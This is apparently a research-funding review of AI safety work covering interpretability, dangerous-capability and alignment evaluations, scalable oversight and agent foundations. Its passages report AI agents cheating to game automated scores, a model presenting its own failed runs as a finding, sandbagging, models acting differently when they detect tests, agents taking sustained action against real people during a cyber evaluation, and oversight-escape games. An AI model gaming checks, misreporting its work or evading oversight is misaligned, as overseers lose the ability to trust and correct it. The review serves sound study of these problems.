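Work on making sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately appears to be past its period of fastest growth, but Jørgensen and Hansen's results suggest that work on labelling their features may not be. Linear probes have nearly reached the maximum score on DeepMind's test of harmful intent, but this is only one measure, and detecting a hidden motive is a different problem because researchers rarely have labelled examples of real ones. Circuit tracing was still at an early stage in 2025, held back by the amount of manual work it required. Progress on NLAs is probably accelerating, though the only evidence is a few results from their first months.

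Giving all of interpretability one position on the growth curve would hide these differences, just as one position for alignment hides the differences among the five lines. Papers on interpretability increased 2.6-fold in 2025, the same year the field's most popular method performed so poorly against simple baselines. The search behind that figure combined sparse autoencoders, probes and other mechanistic work, so it could not have shown researchers leaving one method for another. A funder who relied on the total might have paid for another autoencoder design, and one who looked only at the negative results might have left interpretability a year before its tools proved useful in audits.

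The methods also depend on one another, so their progress can't simply be added together. The attribution graph behind the explanation of the rigged calculator was built from sparse autoencoder features. A method that has stopped improving can therefore still make a newer one more trustworthy.

Researchers also carry their skills from one method to the next, so a new method needs less set-up work. Subhash Kantamneni, first author on the 2025 study that found little use for sparse autoencoders in probing, was one of three lead authors on the NLA paper a year later. DeepMind's team has also moved on to other work, and posts by Engels, one of its members, include research on filtering training data.

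## Evaluations: rapid expansion with instruments that wear out

Researchers gave up on some interpretability methods because simpler ones beat them, whereas tests of AI models more often become useless because the models improve. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building a simulated company network to test how well models can hack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the network in every run they completed. The research that produced this test may not be saturated, even though the test itself nearly is.

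### Tests of ability and tests of behaviour

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model could cause serious harm. Evaluators give it a task such as breaking into a network, often with its safeguards switched off to find out the most it can do. Developers then compare the results with thresholds they set in advance. At OpenAI, a model reaches the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal.

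In an alignment evaluation, researchers put a model in a situation where lying or disobeying would help it, and count how often it does either. Anthropic's blackmail tests on Claude are an example.

A model can't fake a successful break-in, but it could fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In an alignment evaluation, it could fake good behaviour. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, checked for sandbagging when it tested GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI review of the model's written reasoning suggested that it was probably not sandbagging, and also found many instances of cheating.

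The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists 56 papers under capability, autonomy, weapons knowledge and self-replication, and 29 under deception, scheming and sandbagging. Another 57 describe attacks on current models to see what goes wrong.

### Where the money came from

Beth Barnes started ARC Evals, which later became METR, in 2022. Apollo Research followed in 2023, the same year the British and American governments founded their AI safety institutes. AISI studied more than 30 advanced systems in its first two years.

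Governments provided about four-fifths of the $97 million on record for evaluations since 2024. Canada's institute received $36.5 million, Australia's $19.7 million, America's $10 million and the EU's AI Office $9.8 million. Most of the rest came from the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences and an industry-backed fund.

ARC Evals had already tested GPT-4 and Claude before any of this money appears in the records. The work therefore grew less suddenly than the jump in funding suggests. The jump mostly reflects governments starting to fund evaluations.

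### When a test stops being informative

A test measures ability most precisely for models that pass about half of it. Suppose all its tasks are equally hard and a model's chance of success, p, rises with its ability along a logistic curve. The information from each task is then proportional to p(1 − p), as is the curve's slope. At a 98 per cent success rate, evaluators need about 13 times as many tasks as at 50 per cent to measure ability with the same precision.

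By the same formula, a test can become more useful as scores rise. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent managed 2.5 per cent at first. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2, so each project now provides about ten times as much information about the best model as it did a year earlier. But if the score follows a logistic curve through those two points, it will pass 90 per cent in the second half of 2027.

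One model can saturate some tests while failing others completely. The table gives scores for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026. The first four scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The FrontierCyber scores come from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills. Anthropic reported the *Remote Labor Index* score.

| Test | Subject | Score |
|---|---|---|
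| ExploitBench | Exploiting software flaws | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Unfamiliar puzzles | 99.9% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 98% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Using a computer | 72.6% |
| FrontierCyber, easy | Attacking real software and hardware | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | Attacking real software and hardware | 39% |
| Remote Labor Index | Paid freelance projects | about 21% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | Attacking real software and hardware | 0% |

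A perfect score on ExploitBench does not mean that evaluators have run out of ways to test hacking, because FrontierCyber also measures it.

These benchmark scores also measure developers' progress, while a funder of evaluations needs to track how much evaluators know about current models. Rising scores can eventually reduce that knowledge.

### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

AISI used to adapt public hacking puzzles. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explains that these were too simple and unrealistic for advanced systems, so AISI began building its own cyber ranges. It describes a range as a simulated network in which a model must carry out a chain of attacks after gaining its first foothold.

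One of these, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and represents a small, weakly defended company. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. AISI also counted partial progress, so it could rank models that never finished. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Later that month, GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos also completed a range simulating an industrial control system.

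The institute's hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to last much longer.

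The success rate went from zero to the maximum between one model and its successor, so the range never produced informative intermediate scores. Time and cost still distinguish the two successful models. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

Zero Energy therefore stopped being useful for ranking models almost at once, but it worked as a dangerous-capability evaluation because it showed that models can break into a hardened network without human help. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, but AISI still concluded that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. Testing a more capable model on the range can no longer provide reassurance or show how much more dangerous that model is.

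### The time horizon and its ceiling

METR tries to avoid fixed score ceilings by measuring the length of the tasks a model can do, a method described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Evaluators estimate how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by paying people to do it, and fit a logistic curve to the model's results. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half, so h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works on them.

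The method still needs tasks that models fail. In January 2026, METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. A month later, METR said the larger collection was nearly saturated. Cotra (2026) pointed out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

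In November, METR replaced that collection with one that includes much longer tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

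At that rate, making the longest tasks ten times longer keeps the measure useful for about another year. Paying people to complete those tasks would cost about ten times as much per task. Evaluators can save money by estimating the times instead. Faisal reports that most human times in the new collection are estimates, which makes its scale less certain even though its ceiling is higher.

The trend has held up better than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for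 models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A constant doubling time therefore doesn't mean that difficulty rises by the same amount with each doubling.

### A treadmill in place of a ceiling

An ordinary returns curve assumes that progress lasts. A theorem remains proved, but a reassuring test of GPT-4 says almost nothing about GPT-6. If K is the stock of useful knowledge about current models, e is effort per year, a is what each unit of effort adds and δ is the rate at which knowledge loses value, then

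dK/dt = ae − δK.

In a hypothetical case, evaluators spend 10 units of effort a year, each unit adds 10 points of knowledge, and existing knowledge loses half its value every year. The stock of knowledge climbs to 72 points after one year and 140 after five, then levels off at about 144, where new work only replaces what has gone out of date. The latest unit still adds 10 points, as much as the first, even though the stock plotted against total effort looks like the upper part of an S-curve. If funding stopped, half the stock would be gone in a year.

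Total effort no longer determines progress either. Fifty units of effort applied all at once five years ago would leave about 16 points today, while the same fifty spread evenly over the five years would leave 140. A funder who knew only the total could not place evaluations on a single returns curve.

Constant effort can sustain a level of ae/δ. This level falls if models change faster or if each new test takes more effort, which can shift the returns curve downward. The need for safeguards is one reason tests are taking more effort. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that agents with internet access took sustained action against real people during a cyber evaluation. The institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access and introduced live monitoring before resuming most of its work around the start of October.

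Automation has not yet made it easy to replace evaluations that wear out. When METR had models design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Some evaluation work lasts. METR needs its measurements of old models to calculate a trend, and evaluators who have built one range presumably build the next one better. The need to keep replacing evaluations mainly affects judgements about whether a current model is safe.

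### When models recognise a test

A new test can also lose value if the model detects that it is being tested. Anthropic used the written explanations of activations discussed in the previous section to estimate how often this happened with Claude Opus 4.6. The explanations indicated awareness of being tested in 16 to 26 per cent of benchmark transcripts and in under 1 per cent of real use.

Suppose a model misbehaves 4 per cent of the time when it believes a situation is real, and never when it suspects a test. If it recognised a random 26 per cent of tests, evaluators would see misbehaviour in about 3 per cent of all tests, which is still a useful warning. If it recognised 90 per cent, they would see misbehaviour in only 0.4 per cent, or about once every 250 tests on average.

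Models probably don't recognise tests at random, though. Tests for the worst behaviour often need contrived situations, so models may recognise them most easily. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had clean results in some of Anthropic's tests, but these did not hold up once researchers suppressed its apparent awareness of being tested. Such results are weak evidence unless researchers also check for that awareness.

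Models seem to be recognizing evaluations more often. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. Anthropic's rates cover only one model, and the explanations behind them can be wrong, so nobody yet knows how fast recognition is increasing.

Successful hacking tests remain largely valid even when a model knows it is being tested, since a model that recognised Zero Energy as a test still had to break in. This awareness is a bigger problem for alignment evaluations and for capability tests that a model fails.

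### Evidence of continuing returns

New kinds of test still reveal differences that older ones miss. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives models tasks from its own work and grades them by the same standards as its employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found in October that the leading models met 65 per cent of the requirements. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

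The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. A funder can take this as evidence about the marginal value of new evaluations, because this one added information that a large set of existing benchmarks had not.

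This test will also become too easy for AI models. Epoch has already removed a chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try.

Evaluations also affect what companies do. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short in alignment tests. The *Journal* described more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI had earlier expanded testing of its safeguards when it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" cyber threshold.

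Few results in alignment research have had such direct consequences. But the tests behind the shelved release were OpenAI's own, so they provide little evidence about what another grant to an outside evaluator would achieve. OpenAI also released GPT-6.2 Astra with safeguards despite its "Critical" rating, which makes the quality of those safeguards as important as the capability result.

### Where evaluations stand

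Evaluation work has grown steeply since 2022, though the burst of government funding in 2024 and 2025 may not be repeated. Models now score at or near the ceiling on many tests, and on some they reached that level within months of the test's first use.

Capability testing is well past its set-up phase, and harder tests still produce important findings, which evaluators need just to keep up with current models. Alignment testing is probably at an earlier stage, since evaluators still can't reliably tell whether a model behaves well in general or only when it is being observed. If models learn to recognise nearly every test, the present approach could stop making progress long before the problem is solved.

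A one-off grant for another fixed benchmark may therefore yield only about a year of useful information. Long-term support for a team that can keep replacing its tests suits the work better. Research on evaluation awareness could make many alignment tests more trustworthy at once.

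## Scalable oversight: a small line whose problem grows with the models

A hacking test has a clear result, because the model either gets into the network or doesn't. Much of the work people want from advanced models is harder to check. If a model writes a million lines of complicated code, its users may be unable to tell whether the code does what they asked or is even safe to run. Training on human feedback would then reward whatever looks good to people who can't judge it. Scalable oversight is meant to solve this problem.

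### Debate, critique and learning from a weak teacher

In a debate, one model answers a question and another attacks the answer. They take turns until a judge, who knows less than either of them, picks a winner. Training then rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this method in 2018, hoping that lies would be harder to defend than true claims.

The judge doesn't have to follow the whole dispute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. A critic claims that one function returns a wrong value. The change's author traces the function step by step, the critic disputes a step that uses a software library, and the author cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the live system runs a different version of the library. The judge then only has to check which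 version the live system runs.

With perfect debaters and enough rounds, a judge with little computing power could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) cautions against concluding from this that people could supervise models that solve such problems, and argues that research on oversight should centre on learning. Resolution, a non-profit that Irving co-founded in 2026, likewise points out that a safe equilibrium is useless if practical training never reaches it.

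In recursive critique, a model lists the flaws in another model's work, and a person checks the list. If the list is also too hard to judge, another model can criticise it. Recursive reward modelling, a related proposal from 2018, uses models that have learned human preferences to help train more capable ones, which then help train the next. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that critiques have helped people find errors in summaries and code, though critics also invent errors. It cites a 2022 finding that larger models are better critics but also produce work that is harder to criticise.

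Weak-to-strong generalization leaves the supervisor weak and tries to make the student better than its teacher. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained it on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained the large model on correct answers to find its ceiling. The share of the performance gap recovered (PGR) is

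PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher scores 60, the ceiling is 90 and the student scores 75, the PGR is 0.5.

Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language datasets. GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was at about the level of GPT-2, and nearly 80 per cent when training also encouraged it to make confident predictions. Results were much worse for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to real alignment training.

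The real problem may also be harder than the one in this experiment. GPT-4 had already been trained on a great deal of text by people who could do these tasks well, but nobody can supply examples of superhuman performance. Future models will also be good at predicting human behaviour, so they may copy a human supervisor's mistakes more readily than GPT-4 copied a small model's.

### Early debate experiments

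*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people who could chat with an unreliable model did much better than either the model alone or people without help. Later studies compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge questions it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges in three studies from 2023 and 2024 were less accurate under consultancy when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

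That rule may make consultancy look worse than it would be in practice, where a model can choose its own answer. In the experiments most favourable to debate, the judge also had to answer questions about a passage that only the debaters could read. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrank when the judge could read the passage too, so part of the benefit came from debaters quoting evidence. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found smaller gains from debate on mathematics, coding and logic.

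Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, had found a more basic problem while working at OpenAI. Irving described her experiments to 80,000 Hours in June 2026. People debated the answers to physics problems before a judge who didn't know the subject. Barnes fixed several weaknesses in the rules but couldn't fix one. A dishonest debater could give a long, complicated argument containing a mistake that neither side could find. The honest debater might suspect a mistake, but the dishonest one could reply that a real mistake would be easy to point out. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

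### A partial answer in theory

The protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in 2025 changes who has to find the mistake. A prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives each one a probability. The prover must then pick one probability to challenge as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. If neither side can locate the flaw in an argument, the estimator can assign low probabilities to all the smaller claims, and the prover cannot reliably show that any of them is too low.

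"Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate" proves that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using a comparable amount of computation. An honest prover can also win if it has a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in probabilities. An argument that requires 100 independent steps to all be true is unstable, because if the probability of each step drops from 100 to 99 per cent, the probability of the conclusion drops to 37 per cent. The protocol rejects such arguments even when they are correct.

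The paper's first version had an error in its main theorem, which three co-authors found and fixed by redefining stability. The corrected result should last, but nobody knows how much of the work people want to supervise is supported by stable arguments. Even so, Irving, a co-author, told 80,000 Hours that researchers had no good solution to obfuscated arguments and that no current method was certain to work at scale.

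### Oversight across a widening gap

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how oversight changes as the supervised model gets further ahead of its overseer. The researchers used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about 91 per cent of the time. Models played four games in which one side tried to escape oversight and the other tried to prevent it. For each game, the researchers fitted lines relating a model's skill at the game to its general rating.

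They then estimated the chance that oversight succeeds across a general gap of 400 points. The estimates allow for several steps, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next.

| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a fault planted in a program | 10.0% |
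| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate's apparent lead means very little, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. More steps make each gap smaller, but every step has to succeed, and five steps that each succeed 90 per cent of the time will all succeed only 59 per cent of the time. In general, the estimates fall as the gap grows.

These were simple games, and the models behaved deceptively only because researchers told them to. Some trends were also encouraging. In the main debate test, judges improved as general ability increased, while debaters became no better at misleading them. Stronger models did better at the backdoor game because they wrote more backdoors that worked, but these were no harder to detect than weaker models' backdoors.

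### Progress towards a target that moves

The goal of scalable oversight moves whenever developers release a more capable model, whereas an ordinary returns curve shows progress towards a fixed goal. Let G be how far the best models are ahead of unaided human judges, and let B(x) be the largest lead that oversight methods can handle after total effort x. The distance left is G − B(x).

Suppose research raises B, the largest lead the methods can handle, from 100 points to 250, while the models' lead grows from 200 to 450. The methods now handle a lead two and a half times as large, but the distance between B and the models' lead has doubled from 100 points to 200. The marginal value of effort is the slope of B, which can be high or even rising while that distance grows. A funder who plotted only the distance would wrongly think the research had made matters worse.

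Unlike old evaluation results, a method that can handle a lead of 250 points may stay useful when developers release a new model, but only if it works equally well at higher levels of ability. Nobody has shown that it does.

The PGR is a share of the gap between the teacher's score and the ceiling, so it can stay the same while the student's shortfall grows. If the teacher scores 60 and the PGR is 0.8, the student falls 2 points short of a ceiling of 70, but 7 points short of a ceiling of 95.

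More capable models can also help the overseer by acting as judges and critics, so G and B may rise together. For now, the supervised models may be improving faster than their overseers. In December 2026, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues let models choose which side to take, which makes the comparison with consultancy fairer. One model attempted a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with its solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers tested five debater-judge pairs on up to 976 programming problems or 120 logic puzzles.

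In three of the five pairs, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points over consultancy, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting wrong solutions that they would otherwise have accepted. Debate made no significant difference in the other two, where the critic was hardly better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked claims less often once a critic had spoken. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could test for both conditions before relying on a critic.

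A single critique provided almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. Long debates may be unnecessary, or the result may reflect the limits of current models, since Irving says their exchanges break down after a few turns. At the *London Alignment Workshop 2026*, Konstantinos Voudouris of AISI reported that debate can backfire when debaters exploit a judge's systematic biases.

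A critic may not need to be stronger than the model it helps. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), weak models suggested revisions to stronger models' answers, and good suggestions improved results on reasoning and alignment benchmarks. The weak model only had to offer a useful hint, which is easier than solving the task or judging the whole answer.

### AI agents as oversight researchers

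In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 do weak-to-strong research. The agents had to train a 4-billion-parameter model to predict which chat answers people prefer, using labels from a model an eighth of its size. Two human researchers had spent seven days adjusting earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

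Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method also recovered 94 per cent of the gap in mathematics and 47 per cent in coding. The second-best method worked in mathematics but made coding results worse. When researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

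The agents also cheated. Some ran the programs they were supposed to judge, which revealed the right labels. Others changed one answer at a time and watched the score to work out which answer was correct. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, but they disqualified the cheating they detected.

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is nearly saturated on this one dataset, but the problem it is meant to measure progress on remains open. Agents have made progress easier where researchers can score results automatically, which makes people who can design hard-to-game scores more valuable.

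Automation has also reached other alignment work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 agents to reduce known faults such as sycophancy. The agents' best methods could outperform ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers. The comparison favoured the agents, however, because they could experiment and revise, while each researcher had up to eight hours to develop one idea.

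Many important research questions can't be scored automatically. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that agents could produce a convincing but wrong safety assessment without intending sabotage. Training them for human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents built from the same model may also share blind spots. If five checks each have a 20 per cent chance of missing a dangerous flaw, the chance that all five miss it is about 0.03 per cent when the checks are independent, but could be as high as 20 per cent when they share a blind spot.

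Bowkis and colleagues see scalable oversight as one of two leading ways to train agents for such work. The other is to train them on easier tasks and rely on good performance carrying over. They say considerable effort has produced minimal progress so far, and that debate and recursive reward modelling have no good way to combine evidence whose errors are related. Automated research itself needs better oversight, so it can't be counted on to solve scalable oversight.

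### After the Superalignment team

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 and promised it 20 per cent of the company's computing power over four years. The team produced Burns and colleagues' paper. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left.

There is little sign that OpenAI closed the team because its research had stopped making progress. Five months earlier, Burns and colleagues had called their results highly encouraging, and simple changes had produced large gains. They were judging their own work, but nothing in those results suggests that progress was levelling off.

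The promise of computing power ended with the team, but money for the subject did not disappear. AISI's alignment team ran a £30 million programme of alignment research. Resolution, which includes scalable oversight among several areas, is seeking an initial $100 million to $150 million and plans to employ 40 to 80 people within two years.

Much of the work also moved to other organisations. Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, helped write Anthropic's study of automated researchers. Brown-Cohen continued the work on debate at Google DeepMind, and Irving did so at AISI before founding Resolution. Other researchers work on critiques, AI feedback or model monitoring without calling it scalable oversight, so the count of 164 conference papers under that heading is probably too low. The best explanation for the line's later activity is that it lost its largest single commitment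 of resources and then spread across several organisations and names.

### Early on the curve, or already in use

Anthropic writes in its account of its automated researchers that people have discussed scalable oversight mostly in theoretical terms. No method has been proven at scale, and a first attempt to transfer a new method to a production model failed, so it is reasonable to place this line of research before the steep part of its curve.

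Irving's description of the companies complicates that placement. He thinks the plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all include some form of scalable oversight. He also believes that companies have trained models against the models' own critiques since OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, though he can't be certain because he wasn't working at a company then. If he is right, one simple method is already in wide use, and little can be learned from papers and grants about how well it works.

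Companies may be using these methods mainly on work that experts could check if they had the time. Critiques reduce the time experts need, and developers have good commercial reasons to improve them. Supervising work that no expert can check is a different problem, and success with checkable work may not carry over to it. Irving compares the problem to training a Go program against a fixed, weak opponent. The program learns tricks that beat this opponent, then loses badly to a strong one. A model could learn to satisfy a weak judge in the same way.

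The two placements are therefore compatible. Assisted checking is probably on the steep part of its curve, while oversight beyond human ability has not reached that part and may never do so. A funder outside the companies would probably contribute more by funding work on the harder problem, especially theory, which Irving says the companies hardly pursue. The most informative experiments would use tasks whose answers the researchers know but the overseer cannot work out, and test whether a method keeps working as the supervised model gets further ahead of the overseer.

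## Agent foundations: low activity with an unknown ceiling

Debate researchers have a method to analyse, but agent foundations researchers are working on concepts that nobody has yet defined well enough to build on. They ask what it means for a system to choose an action when its own program already determines what it will do, why different minds divide the world into similar concepts, and whether a capable agent could be corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or switch it off. They want mathematical answers before anyone has to rely on them in a powerful AI system.

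Agent foundations produced only 27 papers at the main conferences in eight years. This could mean that the subfield has little left to offer or that it has barely begun, and its best-known result is consistent with either explanation.

### Logical induction

Standard probability theory doesn't allow for uncertainty about mathematics. It requires that if one statement implies another, the second is at least as probable as the first. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. In logic, a true mathematical statement follows from any other, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, and a perfect reasoner would have to be as sure of the digit as of the sum. Real reasoners haven't had time to work out every implication. An AI system has the same difficulty when it predicts what a program will do or what it will itself believe tomorrow.

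*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a standard for such reasoners that treats beliefs as prices. Every mathematical sentence φ has a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner's probability for φ on day n is the price P_n(φ) at which it will buy or sell that share. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved sentences.

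Traders then try to make money from the reasoner. If a trader buys T_i(φ) shares on day i (a negative number means selling), its gain by day n is

V_n = Σ_(i≤n) Σ_φ T_i(φ) × (W(φ) − P_i(φ)),

where W assigns 1 or 0 to each sentence in some way that fits everything on the list so far. A trader exploits the reasoner if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can exploit it.

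A trader can be useful without understanding mathematics. If φ costs 30 cents and "not φ" costs 40, buying both guarantees a profit of 30 cents, whether φ is true or false. A logical inductor can't keep setting prices like these, because the trader's profits would grow without limit.

The main theorem is that a computer program can meet this standard. The program simulates a trading firm that combines more and more traders, each with a limited budget and a small share of the firm. Every day the program looks for prices at which the whole firm gains almost nothing. If any one trader could exploit those prices, its winnings would eventually exceed the others' combined losses, which are at most $2, and the firm would get rich too. Since the firm never gets rich, no trader can exploit the prices.

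Prices and trades depend on each other, so Garrabrant and colleagues require each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices, which guarantees that suitable prices exist. This also avoids a paradox posed by a sentence stating that its own price today is below 50 cents. The sentence is true if its price is low and false if its price is high, but a logical inductor's price for such sentences converges to 50 cents.

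*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) lists twelve properties that researchers had wanted from a good reasoner. Garrabrant and colleagues designed the logical induction criterion to secure two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and the other ten followed. For example, if a program can quickly write out a series of theorems, a logical inductor learns to believe each one by its turn in the series, possibly long before a theorem prover proves it. If the inductor has no efficient way to predict the digits of π, it learns to assign a probability of about 10 per cent to a distant digit being a 7.

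The result also left a lot of work to do. Garrabrant and colleagues called their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It is extremely slow, and its guarantees concern its long-run behavior. They also proved that no program can calculate in advance how long a logical inductor will take to become confident in any given theorem. Such a program could decide whether any given sentence has a proof, which is known to be impossible.

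Users also can't direct the algorithm to work on a particular question, such as Goldbach's conjecture. It has no guaranteed way of answering questions about impossible situations either, which matters for decisions. A deterministic agent comparing three actions has to consider what would happen if its program produced each of them, although the program can only produce one. Logic alone permits any conclusion from the other two cases. Garrabrant and colleagues hoped that a good theory of mathematical uncertainty would deal with this, but they had no satisfactory result.

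### MIRI's change of course

Agent foundations research began to decline before 2024. According to MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, MIRI made agent foundations its focus in 2013 but put its main effort into a different, engineering-heavy programme from 2017 to 2020. Nate Soares, then MIRI's head, wrote in December 2020 that this programme had largely failed. Over the next two years, MIRI kept supporting its agent foundations team but did not try to expand it.

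The update made policy and communications a higher priority than research. MIRI's leaders thought it very unlikely that alignment research would succeed in time to prevent human extinction, and the release of ChatGPT had made politicians and the public more willing to listen. Lisa Thiergart, also at MIRI, disagreed in a footnote, arguing that research remained MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term and that its experience in agent foundations could help regulators.

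In its June newsletter, MIRI (2024) announced that the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become more pessimistic about this kind of work producing significant results in the time available. MIRI considered refocusing the team or hosting it as an independent group with its own restricted funding, but decided against both. In December, MIRI (2024) said it still supported some alignment research.

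*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* records the change as the 2024 closure of an agent foundations organisation with 10 staff. But MIRI still exists, and the team left intending to keep working, so the list may overstate how much research stopped.

The remaining groups are small. Dovetail, for example, averaged two full-time people in 2024, according to a member's comment on the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*. Dellago has announced AIXI Labs, a new organisation named after a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. In *Announcing*, Iliad invited applications for the third in a series of conferences on agent foundations, a five-day meeting at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026 with about 35 places and logical induction among the topics. Iliad also planned a broader conference that August, on mathematical approaches to alignment, for more than 100 people.

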